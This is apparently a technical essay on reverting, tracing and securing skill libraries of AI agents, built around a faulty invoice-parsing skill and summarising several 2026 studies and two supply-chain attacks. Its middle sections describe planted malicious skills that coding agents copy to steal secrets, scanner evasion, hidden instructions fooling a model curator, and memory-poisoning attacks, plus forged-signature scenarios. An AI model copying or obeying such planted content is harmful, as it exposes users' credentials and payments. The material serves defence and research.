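The system accepts the revision only if none of the three measures gets worse. The revision must also preserve the skill's protected purpose, and if it changes a mandatory condition, at least one measure must improve. The check takes little compute because the agent doesn't have to repeat any task.

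A revision that the system accepts is no worse than its predecessor on the stored runs, but it may still not be good. In one example, a rubric treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck in a loop, and the revised rubric required three. Balanced accuracy on 12 stored runs rose from 0.50 to 0.67, and the system accepted the change, even though the new rubric still rejected two thirds of the successful runs.

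In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent succeeded in 95.3% of tasks with the check and 75.0% without it. Without the check, the system accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one measure worse. With it, the system accepted ten. Part of the 20-point gap may be due to differences between training runs. In the same paper, an agent trained without any skills scored 77.6%, while a Skill-V variant whose library never changed scored 73.4%.

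The check would probably miss the fault in E4, because the stored runs contain totals that the old script computed, and replaying them never runs the new script. To catch it, the accounts department would have to keep the original invoices and run each new script on them. Skill-V also overwrites the old version with an accepted revision. It keeps version numbers and the reasons for changes, but if a fault appears a month later, there may be no old text to restore.

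*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which groups of three agents explore Minecraft and share small programs they have written, called skills. The system judges each skill by how it performs in use, counting successes and failures both for the current version and across all versions. The current version's counts return to zero when the agent that wrote the skill changes its code. Each night, that agent sees both sets of counts and a sample of error messages, and can then rewrite the skill or withdraw it from use.

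Keeping a separate count for the current version makes a bad update easier to spot. Suppose an old version of a skill worked in all 400 of its calls, and its replacement fails in three of its first five. The count for all versions is 402 successes in 405 calls, or 99.3%, while the count for the current version is two in five. A ledger could also keep counts for each content hash, so that E6 would start with the record of E3, which has the same files.

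In ten runs with OpenKAGE's default model, the agents revised the code of 160 skills 232 times. After 151 of these revisions, an agent called the skill again. Those skills failed in 31.3% of their 706 calls before the revision and 7.3% of their 1,624 calls after it. Yuan and colleagues warn that this is not a causal estimate. Agents revised skills that had recently failed, and some of these would have done better afterwards anyway, much as the unchanged skill in *Evolve Where It Matters* did.

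The failure rate rose after 29 of the 151 revisions, although for 23 of them the later rate is based on three or fewer calls. Reverting to the previous version would be an obvious response to a confirmed rise, but the agents only rewrite or withdraw skills. The counts also measure only whether a program finished without an error. E4 returns 1.25 without an error, so OpenKAGE would count every wrong total as a success.

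Few experiments compare the same agent with and without a revert. Xiong and Tan (2026) come closest in *EASE*. They trained a model to add, change and delete skills in a library used by other agents. They measured the value of each edit by running an agent with the edited library, then with only that edit undone. In ALFWorld, they made 200 such comparisons for each of three agent models. Keeping the edit raised success by 2.5 to 3.0 percentage points, a net gain of five or six tasks. For edits by an earlier system, the gain was 1.5 to 2.0 points, or three to four tasks. Chance could account for much of the difference between the systems.

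The average edit helped, so undoing edits at random would make these agents worse. But the effect of a single edit is hard to see in everyday results. When Xiong and Tan gave one agent the same 120 tasks in six orders, its success rate varied by 3.3 points, a larger difference than most edits made. A department that compares this month's success rate with last month's could easily miss the effect of a single edit, or credit the edit with a change that something else caused.

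Sometimes it is best to leave a skill unchanged. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model that could either edit a skill or keep it as it was. Forcing the model to make an edit at every step led to worse results on all three benchmarks, though they were still fairly strong.

None of these experiments covers the accounts department's situation, where a fault goes unnoticed for weeks and the agent builds on it before anyone reverts. The benefit of reverting at that stage has to be estimated from the size of the fault and the work needed to clean up.

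### What a revert does not restore

E6 handles later American invoices correctly but leaves every wrong booking in the accounts. If each booking includes the entry hash of the skill that made it, the department can list all bookings made with 1be95d (E4) or 70ca46 (E5). It can then run the original invoices through E6 and correct the bookings that differ. Without those hashes, it has to guess from the dates which bookings to check. Payments and emails are harder to undo. If the agent has paid a supplier 1.25 dollars, or written to dispute a correct bill, somebody has to contact the supplier. The agent may also have saved a note that this supplier's bills are usually about a dollar, and other skills may contain copies of the faulty rule.

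Agents that loaded E5 before the revert may keep using it. Metere's loader, for example, keeps skills fixed for a whole session, so the department would have to restart its agents after adding E6.

E3 may also no longer work with the accounts database. If E5 added a required sales-tax column, the database will reject E3's bookings because they have no value for it. The department can prevent this by keeping such columns optional until the new version has proved reliable.

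Libraries and websites change too. Zhou and colleagues note that outdated dependencies can break skills that would otherwise work. A lockfile records which releases E3 used, but those releases must still be available and run on the current system. A lockfile also can't restore the old layout of a supplier's website. *SKILL.nb* (2026) describes an agent that keeps plain instructions alongside its code and follows them when the code is missing or unreliable. On 258 difficult web tasks, it succeeded 38.4% of the time, compared with 31.0% when it could use only code. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is modest evidence that the instructions help.

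The model may have changed since E3 passed its tests. In Xiong and Tan's experiments, each agent model did best with skills from an editor trained for that model, and scored 2.3 to 10.0 points lower with skills from an editor trained for another. *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that are still in training by ranking the skills again after each update to decide which ones to revise. The department should likewise rerun the 50 invoices and the 50 complete tasks with its current model. If wrong totals are still going into the accounts, it can revert first and test immediately afterwards.

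Finally, a revert can reopen security holes. Suppose E5 had also replaced a PDF library that let a malicious invoice run code on the department's computers. E3's lockfile lists the old library, so restoring E3 exactly would bring the hole back. Before signing E6, the curator should therefore check the changes made after E3 for security fixes. If there is one, the agent can apply it to E3's files and submit the result as a new version. Its content hash will match neither E3's nor E5's, so it needs its own test on the fifty invoices.

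## Reverting when the fault has spread to other skills

E6 corrects parse-invoice, but other skills may also contain the faulty number rule. Suppose the agent wrote a new skill called read-receipt while E4 was current, using parse-invoice as an example and copying its way of reading numbers. The first entry of read-receipt has no parent link, so nothing in the ledger connects it to E4. After the revert, read-receipt will still misread American totals, and the agent may use it as an example for its next skill.

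### How agents copy harmful code into new skills

In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how readily coding agents do this with harmful code. They put 232 ordinary skills in a library and planted eight more that looked useful but contained code for stealing secrets. An agent worked through 153 programming tasks based on real GitHub issues. For each task, the researchers showed it the text of the five skills whose descriptions matched best and asked it to write a reusable tool. The agent could read the planted skills but not call them, so the harmful code could run only if the agent wrote it into a skill of its own.

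All six language models the researchers tested did this. Depending on the model, 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks added a new malicious skill to the library, for a total of 31 to 64 skills on top of the eight planted ones. Nearly all the copies worked when the agent ran them, and sent their data to a test server standing in for the attacker's.

The planted skills contained text that encouraged copying. When the researchers left it out, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks. An honest mistake such as the comma rule could presumably spread the same way, but the study did not measure how often that happens.

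The rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks that call for programming tools and asked for a new skill every time. On all 500 benchmark tasks, DeepSeek's rate fell from 41.8% to 25.8%.

The copies are hard to find afterwards. A list of the planted skills' names matched none of the 275 copies, because the agents had chosen new names. A common code scanner flagged 85% of the copies, but only 7% after a small change to the harmful code. It also flagged 19% of the harmless skills the agents had written.

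### When the copies outlive the original

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the planted skills after one round of 153 tasks and ran five more rounds. Between rounds, they replaced half the library with skills the agent had just written. The infection persisted with three of the six models. The share of tasks that produced a malicious skill roughly doubled for Qwen3-Coder-Next, to 68%, rose slightly for Gemma 4, and stayed about level for Devstral. It fell by half for GPT-OSS and almost to zero for MiniMax and DeepSeek.

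DeepSeek had copied the planted skills most often, so a tendency to copy does not explain these differences. Its copies suited narrow tasks, and the search program did not retrieve a single one in the 765 later tasks. Qwen's copies were general helpers that kept matching new tasks. Wu and colleagues describe the spread with a formula like those used for epidemics:

ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that the agent copies the harmful code from an infected skill it has in view, q is how many times per round the search retrieves that skill, and φ is the share of new skills that enter the library. Each infected skill leads to ρ new infected skills per round on average, so Z infected skills become about Zρᵗ after t rounds. The infection tends to die out if ρ is below 1 and can grow if ρ is above 1.

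The formula predicted the infection's growth poorly. With measurements from the first round, ρ was above 1 for all six models, but the infection grew in only two. The researchers had measured q with each copy alone in the original library, whereas in later rounds the copies competed with many other new skills for the same five places. DeepSeek's library was therefore not necessarily clean. Its copies were retrievable when tested one at a time, so a change in the library could cause them to be retrieved again.

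Wu and colleagues prevented most of this copying by adding four lines to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to distrust demands found in retrieved code and to write only what the task needed. The copying rate fell to 6.7% or less in every test, without a significant drop in completed tasks. A general warning to be careful left the rate at about 30%. They did not test an attacker who knows the wording and designs a skill to get around it. The instruction would also do little against E4, because reading numbers is part of the task and the agent has good reason to copy code for it.

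### Tracing the descendants

To find the copies reliably, the ledger needs to record what the agent was reading when it wrote each skill. Two steps take place while the agent works:

1. A program outside the model lists everything whose full text enters the agent's context. It notes the entry hash of each skill version and the digest of each document, tool result or record of an earlier task.
2. When the agent saves a skill, the program copies this list into the new entry's metadata as its recorded sources. The entry hash protects the list from later changes.

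The other steps begin when somebody finds a faulty version:

3. Start a set of suspects with the faulty version.
4. Add every entry that has a suspect among its parent links or recorded sources. Repeat until there is nothing more to add.
5. Quarantine every skill whose current version is in the set. The search program stops offering it to agents, but the ledger keeps its files.
6. Retest the quarantined skills, oldest first, for the original fault as well as with their usual tests.
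7. Release the skills that pass. Revert each of the others to an earlier version that passes the same tests, or repair or withdraw the skill if there is none. Record every decision in a signed entry.

The search can also start from the digest of a document or task record. This is necessary because an agent that carries out a harmful request can save the harmful step in a new skill that has no bad parent version (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, *Practice Makes Unsafe*, 2026).

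Suppose the accounts department's library holds these eight skills:

| Skill | Other skills in view when the agent wrote it | Comma fault |
|---|---|---|
| convert-currency | None | No |
| archive-email | convert-currency | No |
| parse-invoice | None | In E4 and E5, corrected in E6 |
| read-receipt | parse-invoice (E4), convert-currency | Yes |
| rename-scans | parse-invoice (E5) | No |
| read-bank-statement | read-receipt | Yes |
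| remind-supplier | rename-scans, archive-email | No |
| match-payments | read-bank-statement, convert-currency | No |

Starting from E4, the links lead to these skills:

```
E4 ──┬── E5 ── rename-scans ── remind-supplier
     └── read-receipt ── read-bank-statement ── match-payments
```

The first pass adds E5 and read-receipt to the suspects. The second adds rename-scans, read-bank-statement and E6. A program can clear E6 at once because its files are identical to E3's. The third pass adds remind-supplier and match-payments, and the fourth finds nothing new. Five skills go into quarantine, while convert-currency and archive-email stay in use.

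The department then gives each number-reading script the text "1,250.00". Both read-receipt and read-bank-statement return 1.25. Neither has an earlier version without the fault, so the agent has to repair them, for example with the number rule from E3. The other three don't read numbers, so they pass.

One of these, remind-supplier, might not need a test. Its only link to E4 runs through rename-scans, so once rename-scans is known to be free of the comma rule, remind-supplier can't have inherited it. Skipping the test is safe only if the test of rename-scans is reliable. Malicious code can stay inactive during a test, so if the fault may be malicious, the department should check every descendant.

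### How many sources to record

| What the ledger records | Skills quarantined | Faulty copies found | Sound skills held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent links only | 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Sources the agent says it used | 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Every full text in view | 5 | 2 of 2 | 3 |

In the second row, the agent named read-receipt as a source of read-bank-statement but forgot to name parse-invoice as a source of read-receipt. The search therefore misses both faulty copies, because it can reach read-bank-statement only through read-receipt.

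Recording every text in view avoids such gaps, but the number of suspect skills can grow quickly. Suppose one skill in a library of 100 is faulty, and the agent always has five randomly chosen skills in view when it writes a new one. By the time the library has 500 skills, on average about half will count as descendants of the faulty one, though most of these will contain nothing from it. Real searches return related skills rather than random ones, so an invoice fault would mainly affect accounting skills, but these could be the ones the department needs most.

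The designer should also separate full texts from the names and descriptions that agents load at the start of a session. If the names and descriptions counted as sources, every new skill would descend from every skill already in the library. A list of descriptions is still worth keeping in case someone hides an instruction in one.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, tried to narrow the search by estimating how much each source mattered. Their system, MemLineage, protects the notes that an agent saves between sessions. Each new note c gets a link from every note p in the model's context, with a weight w(p, c) from 0 to 1. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for text from outside. The new note takes the least trusted level among its sources with a weight above a threshold τ:

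trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

The agent can still use an untrusted note to answer a question. But if it tries to make a payment or send an email because of one, a separate program blocks the action.

The simplest version gives every source a weight of 1. Another version uses a second language model to estimate the weights, which keeps some sound notes from being labelled untrusted but can miss notes derived from an untrusted source. Suppose the first link in a chain has a weight of 0.9, and the weight falls by 30% with each further link. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the note at the end of the chain loses its untrusted label, even though each note came from the one before.

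By default, a note with no source above the threshold counts as trusted. When Ouyang and Hou simulated an agent that left out the source, the attack succeeded. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on notes without recorded sources. It stopped this attack, but by their analysis it would also block one of four legitimate workflows.

In a scripted test, signatures alone stopped one of three attacks, while MemLineage stopped all three. Signatures failed, for example, when the agent summarised an attacker's text and signed its own summary. Each result comes from a single fixed sequence of events, so the test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would work in practice. In a small trial with a real model, gpt-5.3-codex, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 runs without protection and in none with MemLineage. Recording and checking a note took less than a millisecond,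 so the added time is no reason to leave out its sources.

A skill ledger can combine the two approaches by recording every full text in view and storing the estimated weights next to the links. When a fault is found, the department quarantines all the descendants and uses the weights to decide which to test first. A wrong estimate then delays a test but doesn't leave any descendant out of quarantine. Similarity fingerprints can also help set the order, and may find copies that the links don't record.

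### Why marks inside the code are not enough

A simpler idea is to put an identifier in each skill's code, such as a comment with its name and version, and hope that copies keep it. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that many would not. Their planted skills contained distinctive text meant to be copied, but agents with a planted skill in view reproduced that text only 25.9% to 53.3% of the time, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, the agent may have borrowed something else from the planted skill or nothing, and searching for the text can't show which.

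The instruction that protects agents from planted skills also makes embedded marks less likely to survive. In a library with no planted skills, the instruction cut DeepSeek's rate of copying harmless helper code from 13.7% to 2.0%. A request in a comment to keep an identifier looks much like the demands that agents have been told to distrust. An attacker can also delete a mark, or copy a trusted skill's mark into a malicious one. A list of sources kept outside the code avoids these problems because it records what the agent read, no matter how much the agent then changes the code.

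### Which runs used which version

As with parse-invoice, the past results need correcting. Match-payments has no fault of its own, but it compared payments with amounts that read-bank-statement had misread. To find the affected results, the department has to know which skill versions each run used.

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, distinguish such a record from an inventory, which lists only the skills that were available. A run record for the accounts department would contain the entry hash of every skill version the agent loaded, the actions it took, the results it stored and any new skills it saved. The department could then find every run that loaded E4, E5, read-receipt or read-bank-statement, and trace the stored amounts into match-payments.

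Xia and colleagues point out that these records show association, not cause. An agent can load a skill and ignore its instructions. If most of the wrong totals came from runs that also loaded convert-currency, that skill would seem just as likely to be the cause as read-receipt. The department can test each skill separately by repeating a few of the runs with only that skill replaced.

Few existing systems keep complete records of this kind. Xia and colleagues compared eight systems with their proposed architecture, and 14 of the 15 functions they rated as partial or unestablished concerned evidence and feedback. Research also pays less attention to how agents govern or recover stored information than to how they accumulate and retrieve it, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a review of 435 works.

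### Risk scores and reversible quarantine

Tracing starts only after somebody has found a fault, whereas SafeEvolve, a system by Mao and colleagues, checks for dangerous skills continuously. When an agent writes or revises a skill, a language model reads the skill's text and history, including its origin, revisions and past results. The model returns a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks the unsafe passages. A second program may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but it may not add anything. SafeEvolve keeps the edited text only if the skill still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise, it puts the original in the library with its score.

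The search program then ranks skills by estimated usefulness and risk. If a task ends in harm, every skill the agent retrieved for that task gets a mark against it, and SafeEvolve retires any skill that collects too many. To reduce the risk of removing useful skills, a variant called SafeEvolve-UP tests each edited skill on a few harmless tasks. If the edit has damaged the skill, the original goes into reversible quarantine.

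Mao and colleagues tested both versions on an agent called OpenClaw, using two existing methods of writing skills. The agent first worked through a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks. The researchers then cleared everything except its skill library and gave it new, harmless tasks, 75 for each method. The table shows the averages for these new tasks and also includes SecureClaw, a rule-based security tool for the same agent.

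| Protection | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harmful outcome | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 17.3% | 5.3% | 60.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced harm by about four fifths, but the agent completed fewer tasks. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of that loss. The protected versions barely differ in harm, since 4.0% and 5.3% of 150 tasks are six and eight tasks. With SecureClaw, harm was about as low and the agent completed more tasks, so SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that the agent retrieved unsafe skills less often.

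The results also show that removing too much can leave the agent able to do less. With retirement switched on, the agent had two fewer harmful outcomes in 150 tasks but completed 30 fewer tasks. Part of this difference may be chance. Still, blaming every skill the agent retrieved for a failed task will retire some that were unrelated to the failure, and a reversible quarantine makes such mistakes less damaging.

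SafeEvolve checks each skill's history separately and doesn't trace a fault forward into other skills. After it retired E4, it would find read-receipt only if the language model detected the same problem there or if read-receipt caused visible harm. It also looks for unsafe actions, and a wrong decimal point might not count as one, so the accounts department would still need recorded sources.

### A signed gate for skills the agent writes

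Wu and colleagues propose a gate that would stop unapproved copies from spreading. Agents can retrieve skills only from the main part of the library, where the curator has signed every entry. New skills written by an agent go into a separate quarantine area that the search program never reads.

Their theorem concerns any infected skill s that an agent writes and any task x in a later round. The probability that the search retrieves s for x is at most negl(λ), which stands for a quantity that becomes vanishingly small as the security parameter λ, roughly the strength of the signature keys, increases. This holds for every model and however the attacker designs the planted skill, on five assumptions:

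- The search program returns an entry only if the curator has signed its full contents and listed that particular copy in an append-only admission log.
- The agent can't reach the curator's signing key, get the curator to sign a skill it wrote, or add entries to the log.
- The agent's new skills stay in quarantine for the whole period that the theorem covers.
- If the main part already contains a malicious skill, it got there by some route that the theorem does not try to prevent.
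- Skill text reaches the model only through the search program, and never through error messages, saved notes or earlier conversations.

The proof has two cases, depending on whether s has a valid signature. If it doesn't, the search program rejects s. If it does, the agent either forged the signature, which is infeasible with an unforgeable scheme, or copied it from an approved entry with exactly the same contents. If the agent copied it, the log still points to the approved entry, so the program doesn't return s.

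Wu and colleagues prove the theorem but report no experiment with the gate. Much of the result follows directly from the third assumption, since a skill that stays where the search can't find it won't be retrieved. That assumption is also hard to keep in practice, because an agent whose skills never leave quarantine can't reuse anything it learns. Wu and colleagues suggest that a curator could review skills and move the good ones to the main part, but acknowledge that safety then depends on how often the curator makes mistakes. Tests by Badhe and Tiwari showed that automatic reviewers make many mistakes.

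The gate also acts too late to stop a new skill's first run, because an agent usually writes and runs the skill in the same task. Wu and colleagues saw this with a filter that rejected malicious skills just before they entered the library. No infected skill was stored, but the harmful code had already run in 49 of 153 tasks. If an attacker keeps getting planted skills into the main part, agents can keep copying from them, although the copies won't spread further. The department therefore also needs to run new skills in a sandbox without access to passwords or payments.

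An unintentional fault can also pass review. The curator signed E4 in good faith, so it would have been in the main part, where the agent could copy from it. But read-receipt would have had to wait for review. Even if the curator had missed the comma rule in read-receipt too, the recorded sources would have linked it to E4. Once someone found the fault, the program could refuse to admit any waiting skill with E4 in its lineage until that skill passed a new test.

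## What a stolen signing key can and cannot do

The gate that Wu and colleagues propose protects a skill library only while the agent cannot use the curator's signing key. A key is compromised when someone unauthorised can make valid signatures with it. Readers then accept the thief's signature on a malicious version of parse-invoice just as they accept the curator's on E3. Hashes and parent links still work after a theft because they don't depend on any secret, but how much they protect depends on which hashes readers saved beforehand.

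### How a thief gets valid signatures

The simplest way to steal a signing key is to copy it, for instance from a backup or an unlocked computer. The curator still has the original, so nothing seems to be missing. The thief can sign any number of statements on their own machine, and give them any date, until readers stop accepting the key.

A thief can also forge entries without copying the key, by getting its holder to sign them. A reviewer might approve an entry hash without looking at the files, or a language model acting as curator might follow an instruction hidden in the skill. An intruder on the curator's computer could send requests to a hardware device that signs whatever it receives. The thief needs the holder or the device for every signature, so the forgeries stop when the department discovers the trick or removes the intruder. If the device records everything it signs, the department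 also has a list of entries to examine, which it would not have if the key had been copied.

With identity-based signing, the thief instead takes over the curator's login or the automated build service that signs for the curator. Each certificate soon expires, but the thief can request more until they lose access. The public log records the time of each signature, so backdating a signature is much harder than with a copied key.

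### Which key the thief holds

A thief with the agent's key can claim that the agent wrote a version, but the version still needs the curator's approval. The main damage is to later investigations. If the department traces a fault to the wrong installation, it will retest that installation's other skills and overlook the real source.

The test service's key is more useful to a thief, who can use it to sign a statement that a faulty version read all fifty test invoices correctly. A curator who trusts the statement may approve the version, or later choose it as the last known good one. If a program approves every version that has a good test result, the test service's key is as useful to a thief as the curator's.

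A thief with the curator's key can approve versions, name the head, sign reverts and block content hashes. If the thief blocks 91d6c8, the content hash that E3 and E6 share, computers that enforce the block will not install the department's best version.

A ledger can limit what each key can approve. In the loader that Metere describes, the list of authorised signers sets the highest verification level each may assign, so someone who steals a key limited to "declared" can't mark a skill as "tested". Even a "declared" key is dangerous if stolen, because the thief can write the skill's list of actions, and the agent doesn't ask about actions on that list.

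A thief cannot deliver a skill with a stolen key alone. They also need write access to the ledger, or control of the server or connection that readers use.

### Four forgeries after E6

Suppose the department's computers have installed E6, whose entry hash is c3d82e. A thief then copies the curator's key and gains write access to the ledger.

The thief can add a malicious E7. This version brings back the sales-tax feature, which the bookkeepers want, but on large invoices it also replaces the supplier's bank account number with the thief's. Its number is 7, its parent link is c3d82e, its files match its content hash, and its signatures are valid, so every computer installs it. Even an honestly run test might not catch it, because the thief can make the script behave normally on the fifty test invoices. But the ledger identifies E7's exact files, so if the department keeps them, an investigator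 can later find out what the script did and which bookings it made.

The thief can also sign a false revert to E4. The new entry has E4's content hash, f83a56, names E4 as the version it restores, and gives a true reason for the revert, that E3 misreads German totals. The entry passes the checks on reverts, and American totals go wrong again. A scanner for malicious code finds nothing, because the honest curator once approved the same script. If the department blocked f83a56 when it discovered the comma fault, its computers will reject the entry. But the thief can add a blank line to the script to change its content hash, then submit it as an ordinary new version.

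A thief with the signing key cannot replace the files of E3 and keep their existing hash. The new files would need the content hash 91d6c8, and the key is not used to compute hashes. The thief would have to find a second preimage for SHA-256, which is infeasible. Programs need to compare the whole digest, because matching only the six digits shown in the example would take about 17 million attempts, which an ordinary computer could make in under a minute.

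In *Agent Skills Has No Integrity Layer. We Built One*, Pico shows why a program needs to check both the hash and the signature. Pico's scheme attaches a signed token to a skill, and the token contains the SHA-256 digest of the skill's folder. Pico signed a skill, added one byte to its README file and ran the checks again. The signature still verified because the token had not changed, but the folder no longer matched the digest. Someone with the publisher's key could sign a new token for the altered folder, and both checks would pass. A user who had pinned the old digest would still reject the altered folder.

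Finally, the thief can rewrite the history from E3 onwards. The forged E3 contains malicious files but keeps the old date and the remark that it passed the fifty invoices. The forged E4 and E5 have their original files, and the forged E6 "restores" the forged E3. The thief computes new entry hashes and signs all four:

| Entry | Original content hash | Forged content hash | Original entry hash | Forged entry hash |
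|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 5f20ab | unchanged | a3e914 | unchanged |
| E2 | 0c77d1 | unchanged | 62b8f0 | unchanged |
| E3 | 91d6c8 | 6a0be2 | d4071c | 0d95f7 |
| E4 | f83a56 | f83a56 | 1be95d | 81c3ea |
| E5 | 2d94e3 | 2d94e3 | 70ca46 | b62f14 |
| E6 | 91d6c8 | 6a0be2 | c3d82e | 47e9d0 |

A new computer in the Zurich office has no saved hash to compare with. The links, numbers and signatures are all correct, and the history looks as if the department found a fault and returned to a tested version, so the computer installs the malicious files.

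A computer that saved c3d82e rejects the same ledger, because its sixth entry has a different hash. Adding a seventh entry doesn't help the thief, because tracing back from it never leads to c3d82e. A printed copy of E3's entry hash, d4071c, would also expose the forgery. But someone who had kept only the hash of E2 wouldn't detect it, because the forged history still contains E2.

The new computer could also detect the forgery if it required a signed test result for the restored version. The genuine result is for d4071c, so it does not match the forged E3, and the thief would also have to steal the test service's key to forge a matching one.

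When the department compares the two histories, it will find a valid signature on each version of E3. The signatures prove that someone used the key to sign two different third entries, but they don't show which one is forged. Anyone who can show that they had d4071c before the theft can settle the question.

### What the ledger still guarantees

An outside copy of the head is an entry hash that someone keeps where the thief can't change it. The last column applies only if they made the copy before the theft.

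| Property | Key safe | Key stolen, no outside copy of the head | Key stolen, outside copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of known versions | Readers can detect any change to the files | Only readers who saved a version's content hash can detect a change to it | Readers can detect a change to any version up to the copied head |
| Authorship | A valid approval came from the curator | Any approval may be the thief's | Approvals in the copy came from the curator. Later ones may be the thief's |
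| Order | The parent links fix it | The thief can rearrange the entries | Fixed up to the copied head |
| Completeness | The storage operator can still withhold the newest entries | The thief can remove any entry and renumber the rest | Nobody can secretly remove an entry up to the copied head. Later ones can disappear |
| Dates | As reliable as the curator's clock | No reliable dates | Entries up to the copied head are at least as old as the copy |
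| Safety | Depends on the review, which missed the fault in E4 | No assurance | Earlier versions are as safe as before. Later ones have no assurance |

The copy should include the signatures as well as the hash, because the entry hash doesn't cover them. If the ledger also stores rejected versions, the thief could now approve one that the curator rejected before the copy was taken. This wouldn't change any entry, and a new reader might accept the version. Comparing the ledger with the copy would show that the approval was added later.

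The theft does most damage to authorship, because a signature is the only evidence of who approved a version.

### The doubtful interval

Once a theft comes to light, the department has to decide which entries it can still trust. Suppose events had gone differently after E6, and the thief had waited before adding anything:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The curator signs E6 |
| 3 June | An auditor saves the hash of E6 and its signatures |
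| 10 June | The thief copies the key |
| 12 June | The curator signs E7, which brings back sales tax |
| 18 June | The thief signs E8, which changes a bank account number |
| 24 June | The curator signs E9, a small correction that the agent made from E8 |
| 1 July | A supplier asks about a missing payment, and the department discovers the theft |

Of the last three versions, only E8 is a forgery. But all three have valid signatures, correct parent links and plausible dates, so a reader can't identify the forgery by checking the ledger. E9 is also harmful, even though the curator signed it, because the agent copied the changed account number from E8. Skills that the agent wrote with E8 or E9 in view may also contain that number.

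The curator may remember approving E7 and E9, or may have kept a list. Either helps the department, but outsiders would have to trust the curator. If the thief, instead of copying the key, had tricked the curator into signing E8, the curator's list would include the forgery.

The department doesn't know that the theft happened on 10 June, so the doubtful interval must start at the last time it can be sure only the curator had the key. If access records rule out a theft before 5 June, the interval starts then, and the auditor's copy from 3 June puts E1 to E6 beyond doubt. Without such records, the interval may go back to the day the curator created the key. The auditor's copy would show that E6 existed on 3 June, but not that the curator had signed it.

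The signer writes the date, so announcing that signatures dated before 5 June remain valid would not solve the problem. The thief could make an entry today with E6 as its parent, date it 2 June and sign it. A reader who relied on the date would believe the entry was made before the theft.

Other evidence can limit when somebody made an entry. The hash of E7 depends on the hash of E6, so E7 must have come after E6, whatever its date. If a witness receives the hash of E7 on 13 June, somebody made E7 no later than that day. These limits don't depend on the curator's clock, but they don't show who signed E7.

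OWASP's *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise*, a June 2026 guide from a security non-profit, recommends that skill libraries be able to revoke a stolen key, a single version by its digest, or an entire publisher. Revoking the key invalidates every skill signed with it, so the department would lose E3 and E6 along with the forgery. Revoking only E8's digest keeps the good versions, but it leaves E9 in use and the thief can still sign something else. The department therefore needs to revoke the key and have someone vouch again for the versions it can still trust.

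Computers may also continue to accept forgeries after the theft is discovered. OWASP recommends that programs check for revocations when they load a skill, and reuse a saved result only for a limited time. If that limit is 24 hours, a computer that checked just before the department revoked the key may accept forgeries for another day.

### Malicious releases with valid signatures

Two attacks in the spring of 2026 show how long such an interval can last. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on the package registry npm. They never stole an npm password or token, as InfoQ (2026) reports, but abused permissions that TanStack's automated release process already had. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for building software, describes the attack in three steps:

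1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. An automated job that measured package sizes ran their code with the project's own permissions, before anyone had approved it.
2. Their code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded software that several jobs shared. The release job later loaded those files.
3. The release job was allowed to request a signing identity. The attackers' code read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

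Each package had a valid attestation, a signed record of where and how it was built. The records named the correct repository, release job and branch. A user who checked that the package came from TanStack's usual builder would have accepted it.

According to SLSA, several news reports wrongly said the attestations met its Build Level 3. npm's attestations meet Level 2, which ties a package to its source and build service but doesn't require the service to isolate builds from each other. At Level 3, a build must not be able to plant files in another build's cache or read the service's signing secrets. Either restriction would have blocked part of this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but it also acknowledges that Level 3 would not help if the source code were malicious.

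Outside researchers and contributors discovered the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. Both release jobs that published them ended with the status "failure" because a test had found a problem, but by then the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the packages. Signature checks don't examine a job's status. SLSA suggests raising an alarm whenever a failed job publishes something.

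Even 20 minutes was long enough to do harm, because the malware ran as soon as someone installed a package. It collected cloud passwords, GitHub credentials and the keys programmers use to log in to servers, then tried to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other organisations. One hijacked build service can therefore let an attacker copy many keys, and each copied key starts a doubtful interval for its owner.

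The second attack lasted much longer. It came through DAEMON Tools, a Windows program that lets a computer use a disk-image file as if it were a real disc. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, found that installers on the program's official website had contained a backdoor since 8 April. The installers carried the developer's valid digital signature. The malware went unnoticed until early May, and the developer then released a clean version.

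The company found the backdoor while studying data from its customers' computers, and Kaspersky notes that the valid certificate had helped conceal it. Several thousand computers in more than 100 countries showed signs of attempted infection. On most, the attackers only tried to collect information about the machine. They sent further malware to about a dozen, belonging to government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations. Such selective targeting leaves fewer victims who might notice something wrong.

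Nobody has published a full account of how the malicious files got their signatures. Rapid7, another security company, lists the attack as unauthorised access to the developer's build or distribution systems. The evidence fits two explanations: the attackers copied the signing key, or they altered the program before the developer's own systems signed it. A user checking the installer would have seen the same valid signature either way.

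Two incidents are too few to establish how long such attacks usually last, but who was looking probably explains much of the difference between 20 minutes and a month. Many researchers watch new releases on npm, whereas a company's private skill library may have no outside observers. The accounts department took weeks to notice the comma fault, which affected ordinary invoices. A malicious version that changed only a few payments could easily go unnoticed for longer.

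### How published designs treat a stolen key

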